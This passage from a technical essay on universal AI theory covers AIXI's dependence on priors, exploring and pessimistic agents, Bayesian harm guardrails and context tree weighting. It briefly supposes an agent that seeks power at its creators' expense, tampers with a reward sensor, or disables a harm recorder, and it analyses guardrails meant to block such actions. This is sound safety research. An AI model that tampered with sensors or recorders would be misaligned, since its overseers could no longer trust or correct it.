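It still gives every environment positive weight, so it is as universal as ξ. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probabilities to all percepts, and the posterior weight of ν stays at

½ / (½ + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε).

If the agent departs from π, it gets nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the value of departing is at most ε/(1 + ε) < ε. The value of following π is the same under ν and ξ. As long as that value is above ε, following π is the only optimal action. With ε = 0.01, ν keeps a weight of 0.99, and AIXI follows π until it expects less than 0.01 from doing so.

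The odds between ν and ξ stay fixed, as with the silver and copper coins, because the agent never takes an action for which they predict different outcomes. One disobedient action followed by any reward would refute ν.

The same change of prior does little harm to a forecaster. It multiplies the weight of every environment by at least ε/2, or 1/200 here, so it raises the limit on total squared error by at most ln 200, or about 5.3. But it can permanently determine an agent's behaviour. A policy that guesses only every third bit of a sequence correctly earns an average reward of 1/3, and a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following it, although random guessing would earn about 1/2. An agent that looks only one step ahead is not bound in this way, because when the policy is about to guess wrong, both obeying and disobeying it earn nothing at the next step under this prior.

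Leike and Hutter agree that the universal machines in their proofs are unnatural, but it is hard to find a precise test of naturalness that would exclude such priors. One proposal is to allow only machines that can simulate a chosen reference machine, and be simulated by it, with short programs. The dogmatic machine might pass this test if the original machine is the reference. With ε = 0.01, it needs only about 7 extra bits to simulate the original machine. The program that simulates the dogmatic machine on the original one has to describe π, but it may also be short. The proposal also leaves open which machine should be the reference.

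### Claims of optimality

In 2003 Hutter wrote that there were strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Two of the supporting results became much weaker evidence for this claim after the 2015 paper, which he co-authored.

AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. If another policy does better than a policy π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. One of the environments on the list produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if π's action is taken and 0 forever otherwise, so the other policy does worse than π there.

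The second result is that AIXI's score on an intelligence measure proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter depends on the choice of universal machine. The measure sums a policy's value over all environments, weighted by the universal prior. By linearity, this sum equals V_ξ^π before the first step, so AIXI has the highest score by definition when both use the same machine. But if AIXI uses a dogmatic prior from one machine and the measure uses another machine, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. On a suitable machine, a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence and that no remaining optimality result is both non-trivial and independent of the machine.

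They find one standard that does not depend on the machine and that some agents can meet. It requires the agent's value to approach the best value available, on average over time. Laurent Orseau had shown that AIXI doesn't meet this standard in all computable environments, while agents with an additional drive to explore can. But the standard compares an agent only with the best it could do from its current situation. An agent that goes through the door and finds an empty room meets the standard because no action there is better than any other, though it isn't clear that this agent does better than one that pulls the lever forever.

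### Missing probability and the choice of action

AIXI maximises a reward that arrives as part of its percept. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace this reward with a utility function that assigns a number to each whole history. They do so partly for safety, because an agent that maximises an external reward arguably has a reason to seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they choose to give. A utility function would let people specify the goal separately from such a reward. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference to the utility.

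The agent still evaluates policies with ξ, but ξ is a semimeasure, so part of its probability is missing. One interpretation is that the missing part is the chance that the interaction ends, which many authors equate with the agent's death. The other is that some hypotheses have stopped making predictions, so the agent doesn't know what comes next. Under this second interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy by assuming the missing probability is filled in the worst possible way.

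The two readings can recommend different actions. In an example from the paper, action 1 pays 1 at every step. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that no percept arrives and nothing follows. (These rewards go beyond the usual range of 0 to 1.) The reward at step t counts with weight 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth

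2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

so action 1 is better. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays 1 at every step, since no smaller reward is possible in this example. The value v of always taking action 2 then satisfies v = ½ · 1 + ½ · (1 + v/2), which gives v = 4/3, so action 2 is better. The probabilities are the same in both calculations.

The death reading treats hypotheses as claims about the world, while the ignorance reading treats them only as sources of forecasts, so the choice between these views can change what an agent does. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, but they don't think ignorance by itself justifies assuming the worst. For ordinary rewards that are never negative and can be 0, the two readings give the same values, because the worst continuation gives zero reward, as death does.

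### Goals about hidden facts

A utility function on histories still can't express a goal about something that never shows up in the history. Consider again the island from which no news will ever come. Suppose sending supplies costs 0.1 and does 1 unit of good if storms strike the island. Two hypotheses agree about every percept the agent will ever receive, but only one of them includes the storms. The utility now depends on the hypothesis as well as on the history, so the agent has to maximise

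Σ w(ν | h) · (expected utility under ν, given that ν is true).

The agent can't compute this sum from ξ alone, because the utility differs between hypotheses that make the same predictions. It should send supplies if the storm hypothesis has a weight above 0.1, so two agents with weights of 0.9 and 0.01 should act differently, even though they would make identical forecasts forever. No percept can change the odds between these hypotheses, so each agent's decision depends on its prior. The decision also depends on how the mixture is divided into hypotheses, which made no difference to AIXI.

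A designer could avoid the problem by putting a sensor on the island, so that the state of the islanders becomes part of the percept. The agent's goal would then be to get good readings from the sensor. If it could do that more easily by tampering with the sensor than by sending supplies, tampering would be the correct choice given its predictions.

### An agent outside its world

AIXI also treats itself as separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the original AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist", like someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how the player decides. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, so other physical events can disturb its computations.

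The problem arises because AIXI's hypotheses take the actions as given, as the double bar in the notation indicates. They can predict what follows an action but not how actions are chosen. AIXI can learn about an environment that starts to ignore its actions. But when it plans, it assumes that the same rule will choose its actions at every later step, so it can't represent the possibility that someone will replace its program tomorrow with one that chooses differently.

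An obvious remedy is to predict actions and percepts together. Hutter mentioned this in 2003 as the only remaining alternative to his definition. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It applies M to the combined sequence of actions and percepts, and uses the ratio M(hae)/M(ha) to predict the next percept e after history h and action a.

The denominator now includes the probability of the agent's own actions, so a hypothesis gains weight if it predicted those actions well, whereas AIXI counts only percepts as evidence.

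Joint AIXI also loses the guarantee of on-policy convergence. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so possibly none of its hypotheses describes how its actions arise. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst possible sequence of actions, in an environment that returns the agent's action, 0 or 1, as its reward. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the correct rewards falls to zero, while AIXI's own mixture always gives them at least the prior weight of this environment. M itself fails in the same way on the sequence with copied symbols.

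Rescaling M's probabilities helps here too. The predictions then become correct in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. Nobody knows whether this also holds in environments that involve chance, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure.

### The specialists' reply

Wyeth and Hutter agree with the criticism of the original AIXI but argue that better variants exist. They favour reflective AIXI, which Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the same device. The oracle avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random. When the agent's hypotheses can use the oracle, they include environments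 that contain agents like reflective AIXI itself. The problem is then realizable again, and the agent has no reason to treat its own actions as an adversary's.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has a second mixture ζ over policies it might be following. For each possible next action, it uses ζ to predict how it would behave afterwards, rather than planning its later actions, and it takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is arguably similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

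Because Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions, it can make mistakes that AIXI avoids. Suppose an ordinary button gives a reward of 0.3 per press, while a special button gives 0 on the first press and 1 on the second. Over two steps, AIXI would press the special button twice, for a total reward of 1. Suppose Self-AIXI predicts that after pressing the special button once, it would press it again with probability 0.2 and otherwise press the ordinary button. It then values the first press at 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.44, so it presses the ordinary button twice instead, for a total of 0.6. It would in fact have pressed the special button a second time, but it never finds this out because it never presses it once.

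Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's value approaches the optimal value. Their proof assumed that the agent's own policy is among the policies in ζ, but they didn't give a set of policies for which this is true. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* constructs such a set using reflective oracles. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) instead has the agent occasionally take a random action, so it eventually tries everything. Self-prediction doesn't remove the need to explore, as *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) points out. In the example with the door, Self-AIXI would pull the lever forever, as AIXI does. With random actions, it would eventually go through the door, whatever is behind it.

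### Actions as evidence about other agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-authored, develops joint prediction into a theory of several agents. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which describes the agent together with its surroundings. An agent can then learn something about similar agents from its own action.

Their main illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. Say that each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. Suppose the agent's joint predictive distribution assigns probability 0.9 to the twin matching the agent's choice, whichever it is. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54 and defecting 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.28, so the agent cooperates. For AIXI, the twin cooperates at this step with a probability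 q that doesn't depend on AIXI's own choice. Cooperating is worth 0.6q and defecting is worth 0.2 + 0.8q, which is larger for any q, so AIXI defects.

Philosophers disagree about which of these is rational. Causal decision theorists defend defection, since the choice can't influence the twin and defecting earns a higher reward whatever the twin does. Evidential decision theorists reply that copies who reason this way get 0.2 each instead of 0.6. Both agents in the example choose using only a predictive distribution, so relying on one doesn't determine which choice to make. One also has to decide whether the agent's own action counts as data.

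Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent that prefers simpler explanations should treat its own policy as evidence about its environment. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the similar agents can share most of one program. They prove that under a universal prior the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

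The guarantees again require the true hypothesis to have positive weight, which is hard to ensure when agents predict each other. If each agent adds the other's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change, which would make the other's hypotheses out of date. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a universal predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

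This answers much of the objection that an AIXI-like agent can't model itself as part of the world, but only for agents with unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter consider that requirement a serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and say it isn't clear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own program. The off-policy problem also remains. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues come close to an equilibrium in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs, but an agent that pulls the lever forever because it wrongly expects an empty room behind the door is already doing that.

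## Agents that use the posterior weights

AIXI chooses its actions using only the mixture ξ, so the way ξ is divided into hypotheses doesn't affect what it does. Other agents also use the posterior weights, either to explore more than AIXI does or to take fewer risks. Two such agents can have the same mixture and make the same forecasts forever, but act differently because their designers listed different hypotheses.

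### Seeking information

Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents try to learn about their environment instead of collecting reward. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that they differ from the ordinary Bayesian agent only in their utility function. The information-seeking version measures its uncertainty by the entropy of the posterior, which is the average of −log₂ of the posterior weights. This entropy is 1 bit when two hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The agent chooses the policy it expects to reduce the entropy most.

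*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an equivalent formula for the expected reduction after history h:

expected information = Σ w(ν | h) · KL(ν, ξ | h).

Here KL is the relative entropy between ν's forecasts and the mixture's over the agent's planning period. A hypothesis contributes nothing if its forecasts match the mixture's.

Consider the first toss in the two-coin example. The mixture gives a 1 a probability of 1/2. The relative entropy of the 1/4 coin from this forecast is

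1/4 · log₂(0.25/0.5) + 3/4 · log₂(0.75/0.5) = 0.189 bits,

and that of the 3/4 coin is the same. Ben, whose only hypotheses are the two coins, therefore expects 0.189 bits from the toss. Ann gives a third of her weight to the even mixture of the coins. This hypothesis always agrees with her overall forecast and contributes nothing, so she expects two thirds as much, or 0.126 bits. Someone who treats the even mixture as the only hypothesis expects to learn nothing.

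| Hypotheses | Expected information from the first toss | Expected information from all tosses |
|---|---|---|
| The two coins | 0.189 bits | 1 bit |
| The two coins and their even mixture, 1/3 each | 0.126 bits | 0.667 bits |
| The even mixture alone | 0 | 0 |

These differences can change what an agent does. Suppose it can toss a coin from box A or box B, each of which holds either a 1/4 coin or a 3/4 coin with equal prior probability. The coin in box A is untossed, and the one in box B has shown 1, 1, 0. With Ben's hypotheses for both boxes, the next toss is expected to give 0.189 bits of information from A and 0.143 from B, so an agent that looks one toss ahead chooses A. If the designer uses Ann's hypotheses for box A and Ben's for box B, the figure for A falls to 0.126 bits and the agent chooses B, even though its forecasts for both boxes are unchanged.

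Orseau's earlier version, the entropy-seeking agent, avoids this problem because it uses only the mixture ξ. It maximises the expected value of −log₂ ξ for its future percepts, so it prefers percepts that are hard to predict. If every hypothesis is deterministic, the two agents have the same goal, because a percept is then unpredictable only to the extent that the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Their goals can differ when hypotheses involve chance. Suppose one button tosses the hidden coin from the two-coin example and another tosses an ordinary fair coin. The entropy-seeking agent never has a reason to prefer the hidden coin, because the fair coin always offers 1 bit of entropy and the hidden coin never offers more. The information-seeking agent chooses the hidden coin, because it can learn nothing from the fair one.

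Because knowledge-seeking agents don't have to balance learning against reward, they can learn what would follow from actions they don't take. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both versions are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments, meaning that their performance converges to the best possible. In the locked-room example, AIXI pulls a lever forever because it assigns a 0.9 probability to the room being empty. The information-seeking agent goes through the door at once because it expects to gain 0.469 bits of information by doing so and none by pulling the lever.

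Few people would want an agent that ignores reward, so Lattimore designed BayesExp to seek both reward and information. It acts like AIXI unless the most information it could expect to gain exceeds a threshold, which shrinks over time. If the threshold at step t is 1/t bits, BayesExp goes through the door at step 3. Suppose the designer rewrites the same mixture, giving a weight of 0.99 to the mixture itself as one hypothesis and dividing the remaining 0.01 between the two rooms as before. The expected gain from going through the door is then 0.0047 bits, and BayesExp goes through it at step 214. If the mixture is the only hypothesis, BayesExp never goes through the door.

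### Acting on one hypothesis at a time

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is another way to explore. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights, and acts as if it were true. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to any countable list of environments that includes the true one. Its agent follows the best policy for the drawn hypothesis long enough to cover most of the discounted weight of future rewards, then draws again.

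The expected difference between the best available value and the agent's value provably goes to zero. As data accumulate, the hypotheses that keep their weight come to agree with the true environment about what happens under the agent's own policy. The agent may draw any of these hypotheses and follow the best policy for it, so they must also come to agree with the true environment about each of those policies. Suppose the agent draws ρ when the true environment is μ. In ρ, the best policy for ρ is worth at least as much as the best policy for μ. Since ρ and μ nearly agree about the value of both policies, the best policy for ρ must also be nearly the best in μ.

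The agent can still make mistakes infinitely often, as long as their probability at each step goes to zero. The guarantee also doesn't require the agent to avoid traps such as the locked room. If the environment always lets the agent recover from its mistakes, and the discounting meets some mild conditions, the agent's average loss per step compared with the best policy for that environment goes to zero.

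In the door example, the agent has a 0.1 chance at each draw of choosing the hypothesis that the room gives a reward, so on average it goes through the door at the tenth draw. If the mixture itself is one of the hypotheses and has weight 0.99, the chance falls to 0.001 and the average wait rises to 1,000 draws. An agent that draws the mixture acts as AIXI would, so if the mixture is the only hypothesis, Thompson sampling is the same as AIXI.

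Leike and colleagues point this out for the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, which include their own mixture. They present it as a way to give Thompson sampling nearly the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter intelligence measure. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) also uses a list that contains its own mixture, to prove that Thompson-sampling agents come close to an equilibrium in unknown shared environments. Designers could shift weight to the mixture in that list too.

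More exploration can reduce an agent's total reward. In another example from Leike and colleagues, one arm of a slot machine is known to pay almost 1, and exactly one of n other arms pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. If n is 100 and the known arm pays 0.999, an agent that always pulls it loses 0.1 over 100 steps compared with someone who knows the best arm. Thompson sampling searches for the best arm and loses about 50. If the agent draws again at every step, putting 0.99 of the weight on the mixture reduces the loss to about 1, because the agent then usually pulls the known arm. This change of notation helps here by limiting the search, although it makes the agent slow to find a valuable room in the earlier example.

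### Planning for the worst

Other agents use the posterior weights to act cautiously. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) selects hypotheses in descending order of posterior weight until their total weight exceeds a number β, such as 0.95. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across these hypotheses.

Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent also has a mentor, such as a human, who can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its posteriors. It defers to the mentor if the modeled mentor's expected value in that environment exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring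 goes to zero.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be an event that the agent's designers would want to avoid but may not know how to describe. If the list contains every environment in a suitable complexity class (a set of problems that programs can solve within given limits on time and memory), the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

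1 − (1 − β) / (c · w(μ)).

The number c is the ratio of the prior weights of the true environment μ and an environment μ_E that is the same as μ until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. As long as E hasn't happened, the two make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. The weight of μ is unlikely ever to fall far, so μ_E keeps some weight too. If β is high enough, μ_E is always among the hypotheses the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

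Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior relies on the same mechanism, but here the agent benefits from a threat it never tests. However, the guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c is 0.001, β must be at least 0.9999999 for the probability to reach 99 per cent. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could act for a long time first, which would raise the weight of μ before the agent takes over but wouldn't change c.

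The worst case also depends on how the designer writes the mixture. We ignore the mentor here. If the odds in the door example were reversed, so that the room gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and was empty with probability 0.1, a pessimistic agent with β = 0.92 would act as follows.

| Hypotheses and weights | Those the agent considers | Worst-case value of the door | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
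| Paying room 0.9, empty room 0.1 | Both | 0 | Lever |
| Paying room 0.6, mixture 0.333, empty room 0.067 | Paying room and mixture | 0.9 | Door |
| Mixture 1 | Mixture | 0.9 | Door |

Duplicate hypotheses can have the opposite effect. With β = 0.85 and only the two rooms as hypotheses, the agent considers only the paying room and goes through the door. If we split the paying room into ten hypotheses that differ only in the colour of walls the agent will never see, each has a weight of 0.09. The empty room, at 0.1, then ranks first, and the agent stays with the lever. Duplicates don't affect the other two designs this way, because information gain and Thompson sampling depend only on the total weight of the copies.

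### Bounding the probability of harm

A guardrail is a check that can block another system's actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose one that estimates the probability of harm from each action. They compare the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member is right. In a vote, the majority may overrule that member's correct warning of harm. The guardrail therefore uses the highest estimate of harm from any hypothesis that is still plausible.

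If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the guardrail can select the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this hypothesis gives harm at least as high a probability as the true one does. Independence also removes most of the notation problem, because every hypothesis has to be a distribution for a single observation, which excludes Ann's even mixture. The proof also requires the hypotheses to be distinct, which rules out duplicates, and the posterior then concentrates on the true hypothesis.

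Bengio and colleagues consider independence unrealistic, so they also give a bound without it. A hypothesis counts as plausible if its posterior weight is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior weight of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis is always plausible, and so the highest harm estimate among the plausible hypotheses is never below the true value.

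Suppose that in the two-coin example a 1 means harm, and a guardrail blocks any toss whose harm probability is above 0.7. After 1, 1, 0, the predictive probability of harm is 0.625, so a guardrail that uses it allows the next toss. Now suppose the guardrail uses the worst estimate among the plausible hypotheses. With Ben's hypotheses and α = 0.04, both coins are plausible, so the worst estimate is 0.75 and the guardrail blocks the toss. If the prior instead puts 0.96 on the even mixture and 0.02 on each coin, only the even mixture is plausible after 1, 1, 0, so the worst estimate is 0.625 and the guardrail allows the toss.

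The theorem accounts for this difference through the prior weight of the true hypothesis. With Ben's hypotheses, α = 0.04 guarantees that the bound is valid with a probability of about 92 per cent. With the other prior, the same guarantee requires α below about 0.0016. A designer who knew the true hypothesis's prior weight could adjust α, but the guardrail exists because nobody knows which hypothesis is true.

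Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The expected reward of each arm depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values, which gave 1,024 hypotheses, and a reward above a certain level made the machine explode. Over 10,000 runs of up to 25 steps each, the guardrail blocked almost everything when α was very small, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the predictive, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The test doesn't show a clear practical advantage for using the worst case over the average.

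Bengio and colleagues list too much caution among the open problems. A simple hypothesis can fit any amount of data and still predict that some harmless action is dangerous, and it can keep its posterior weight as long as nobody takes that action. Searching for the worst plausible hypothesis at run time also takes a lot of computation.

### From the worst case to an honest predictor

This guardrail is part of a larger programme on "Scientist AI", a proposed AI that would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a design with two parts, one that generates causal theories and another that uses them to answer questions. Its intended uses include speeding up science and checking the actions of less trustworthy AI systems.

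The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies more on an average and doesn't search for the most pessimistic plausible theory. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. The guardrail compares the Predictor's estimates of the log odds of harm if the system answers a question and if it doesn't. Suppose the probability of harm is 2 per cent with an answer and 1 per cent without one. The log odds then differ by about 0.70, and the system withholds the answer if the threshold is lower than that.

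The safety argument has also changed since the 2024 bound, which concerned the probability of harm under the true hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues now argue that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that is dangerous by the standard of the ideal posterior. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that these patterns are rare among untrained networks, and that training doesn't favour them because it never rewards a prediction for its consequences. The result depends on assumptions about training, and it doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. In the coin example, a Predictor that gave a harm probability of 0.625 would count as honest even if the 3/4 coin was in use.

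The Predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over explanations. A second network proposes the explanations, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is and what would follow from it. If the Predictor's probabilities are consistent, the two methods agree, as the ratio and the average do for the two coins. If they are inconsistent, its answers would depend on how someone divided the question, so even averaging wouldn't avoid the problem of notation. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests current language models for this consistency. It notes that earlier work found that they break simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one.

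### A defect, or a distinction that agents need

One response is that any dependence on notation is a defect. Ann and Ben expect the same outcomes from every possible action, so it is hard to see why one of them should be more curious or more careful. *AIXIjs* (2017) calls knowledge an objective quantity only "up to a choice of model class and prior", and nothing in the agent's experience can show that the choice was wrong.

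For exploration, a designer can remove much of the dependence by measuring how much information a toss gives about later tosses instead of about the coin. In the two-coin example, the first toss gives 0.046 bits of information about the second and 0.189 bits about all later tosses. Both figures depend only on the mixture, so they are the same for Ann and Ben. A fair coin scores zero, so this measure avoids the entropy-seeking agent's mistake. In an interactive problem, the designer would also have to specify which later actions to consider, since the agent's future percepts depend on them.

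The other response is that an agent needs to distinguish chance from ignorance, and a single averaged forecast hides the difference. A forecast of 1/2 could come from a fair coin or from uncertainty between two biased coins, one that lands 1 with probability 1/4 and one with probability 3/4, but the agent has something to learn only in the second case. This is a good objection to using only the next forecast. It is a weaker objection to using the whole mixture, because the mixture's probabilities for longer sequences differ between the two cases. The sequence 1, 1 has probability 5/16 with the two biased coins and 1/4 with the fair one.

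A cautious agent may need to distinguish between hypotheses that the mixture averages together. Bengio and colleagues (2024) compare the hypothesis that harm is whatever actually hurts someone with the hypothesis that harm is whatever a system records as harm. While the recorder works, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so their odds don't change. They differ about an action that would disable the recorder. A guardrail that averages them may allow the action if the first hypothesis has little weight, but one that uses the worst case will block it as long as the first hypothesis remains plausible and counts tampering as harm.

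The guarantees for Thompson sampling and the pessimistic agent also hold for any list that gives the required hypotheses positive weight, provided the designer can set the pessimistic agent's β high enough. A different list may change how long the agent takes to explore or how high β has to be without removing the guarantee. The defect is therefore more serious for an agent with fixed settings than for the theorems. But real agents have fixed settings, and only someone who knew the weights of the true hypothesis and its variants could tell whether those settings were cautious enough.

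### What a canonical list would need

A canonical list of hypotheses would remove the designer's choice. It would have to exclude hypotheses that merely combine others, but banning all averages would exclude too much. It would rule out even the fair-coin hypothesis, which is an average of one hypothesis where the first toss is certain to be 1 and another where it is certain to be 0, with all later tosses fair in both.

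Taken to its limit, such a ban would leave only hypotheses that predict every toss with certainty. The worst case would then be far too pessimistic, because for any toss that might cause harm, some hypothesis predicts that it definitely will. If the list contained only the mixture, the worst case would be the same as the average, so the agent would be no more cautious. The right list would keep the chance that remains after an agent has learned everything it can, and separate the possibilities it could still learn to tell apart. Jackson and colleagues' two requirements do this for the coins, but their theorem doesn't provide such a list for M.

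The list would also need a rule for duplicates. Merging all observationally equivalent hypotheses would stop wall colours from affecting the pessimistic agent, but it would also merge real harm with recorded harm. The rule therefore has to depend on what people care about as well as what the agent can observe. The designer would still need a way to choose the prior odds between hypotheses that no observation can separate.

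Scientist AI takes its distinctions from human language. Its Predictor gives probabilities to statements such as "this action would injure someone", so dividing the hypotheses differently doesn't matter if every statement keeps the same probability. The training data should record most texts as claims that someone made, not as facts. Bengio and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for this conversion but don't give a complete method.

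## Context tree weighting, and what every computable predictor misses

No program can compute M, so running a Bayes mixture on a computer requires a smaller set of hypotheses. Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, uses a set that is tiny compared with M's but still far too large to go through one hypothesis at a time, yet it computes the exact mixture quickly. Like every computable predictor, it fails on some sequences that a program can generate.

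### Trees as hypotheses

Each hypothesis is a suffix tree, which specifies how much of the recent past matters for the next symbol. The simplest tree uses the same chance of a 1 at every step, whatever came before. Another tree uses one chance after a 0 and a different chance after a 1. A tree can also use more of the past in some cases than in others. For example, it may use only the last symbol if that was a 1, but the last two if it was a 0. The set contains every tree that uses at most the last D symbols, where D is the depth.

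Trees can describe a source with a long memory using few parameters. *Bayesian context trees* (Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three possible symbols, where the next symbol sometimes depends on the previous five. A model with separate probabilities for every five-symbol past would need 486 parameters, but the tree needs only 26.

A tree of depth at most D either ignores the past or splits on the last symbol. If it splits, each of the two cases has its own tree of depth at most D − 1. The number of trees is therefore

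N(D) = 1 + N(D − 1)², with N(0) = 1,

which gives 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 trees for depths 1 to 5.

The context of a symbol is the run of symbols just before it. A tree specifies which contexts to distinguish, but the chance of a 1 after each context has to come from the data. Context tree weighting uses the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimator. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed a context so far, the estimated probability that a 1 comes next is

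(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1).

The estimated probability that the next symbol is 1 is 1/2 before any data and 1/4 after a single 0. The estimator is itself a posterior predictive for a coin whose chance of showing 1 could be anything between 0 and 1, with somewhat more prior weight near the two ends. Multiplying the estimates for successive symbols gives the probability of the whole sequence, written KT(a, b), which depends only on the counts of zeros and ones, not on their order. For three zeros in a row, it is 1/2 · 3/4 · 5/6 = 5/16.

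### The recursion

The algorithm stores one large tree with a node for every context of up to D symbols. Each node counts the zeros and ones that have followed its context *s*, and KT(s) is the KT probability for those counts. The node also has a value W(s). At full depth, W(s) equals KT(s). At all other nodes,

W(s) = ½ · KT(s) + ½ · W(0s) · W(1s),

where 0s and 1s are the contexts that extend one symbol further into the past. The first term covers the trees that stop looking back at this node, and the second covers those that look further.

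The value at the root, where the context is empty, is the Bayes mixture's probability for the whole sequence. At depth 2, for example, the second term at the root is

½ · (½ KT(0) + ½ KT(00) KT(10)) · (½ KT(1) + ½ KT(01) KT(11)).

Multiplying out the brackets gives four products, each the probability of the data under one of the four trees that split at the root, weighted by 1/8. The tree that ignores the past has a weight of 1/2, so the five weights add up to 1. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) proves by induction that the root gives the exact mixture for any maximum depth. A tree's prior weight halves with each node, not counting nodes at full depth, so larger trees generally start with less weight.

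A new symbol changes the counts only at the contexts that match the recent past, one for each length from 0 to D. At depth 5, the algorithm updates six nodes, whereas a forecaster with a separate weight for each tree would update 458,330 weights. At depth 96, the number of trees has more than 10^28 digits, but each new symbol changes only 97 nodes.

### A depth-1 example

Suppose the data are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the symbol before them was a 1. With a maximum depth of 1, there are two trees, one with no memory and one that uses the last symbol as context.

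The tree with no memory counts three zeros and three ones, so its probability for the data is KT(3, 3) = 5/1024. The other tree keeps separate counts for the symbols after a 1, which are three zeros, and the symbols after a 0, which are three ones. Each set of three has a probability of 5/16, so the tree's probability for the data is (5/16)² = 25/256, or 100/1024.

| | No memory | One-symbol memory |
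|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of the data | 5/1024 | 100/1024 |
| Posterior weight | 1/21 | 20/21 |
| Probability that the next symbol is 0 | 1/2 | 7/8 |

Averaging the forecasts by posterior weight gives a probability of 1/21 · 1/2 + 20/21 · 7/8 = 6/7 for a 0.

The algorithm gets the same answer by dividing one root value by another. The root value for the six symbols is ½ · 5/1024 + ½ · 100/1024 = 105/2048. If a 0 follows, the probabilities under the two trees become 5/2048 and 175/2048, and the root value becomes 90/2048. The predictive probability of a 0 is therefore 90/105, or 6/7.

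On every sequence, the mixture's log loss exceeds that of any tree with fixed chances by at most the sum of two terms. The first, for not knowing the tree, is minus the logarithm of the tree's prior weight. The second, for not knowing the chances, is about half of log₂ n for each chance the tree uses, where n is the number of symbols. For the tree with one-symbol memory, the sum over 1,000 symbols is at most 12 bits.

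### Exact posteriors for trees

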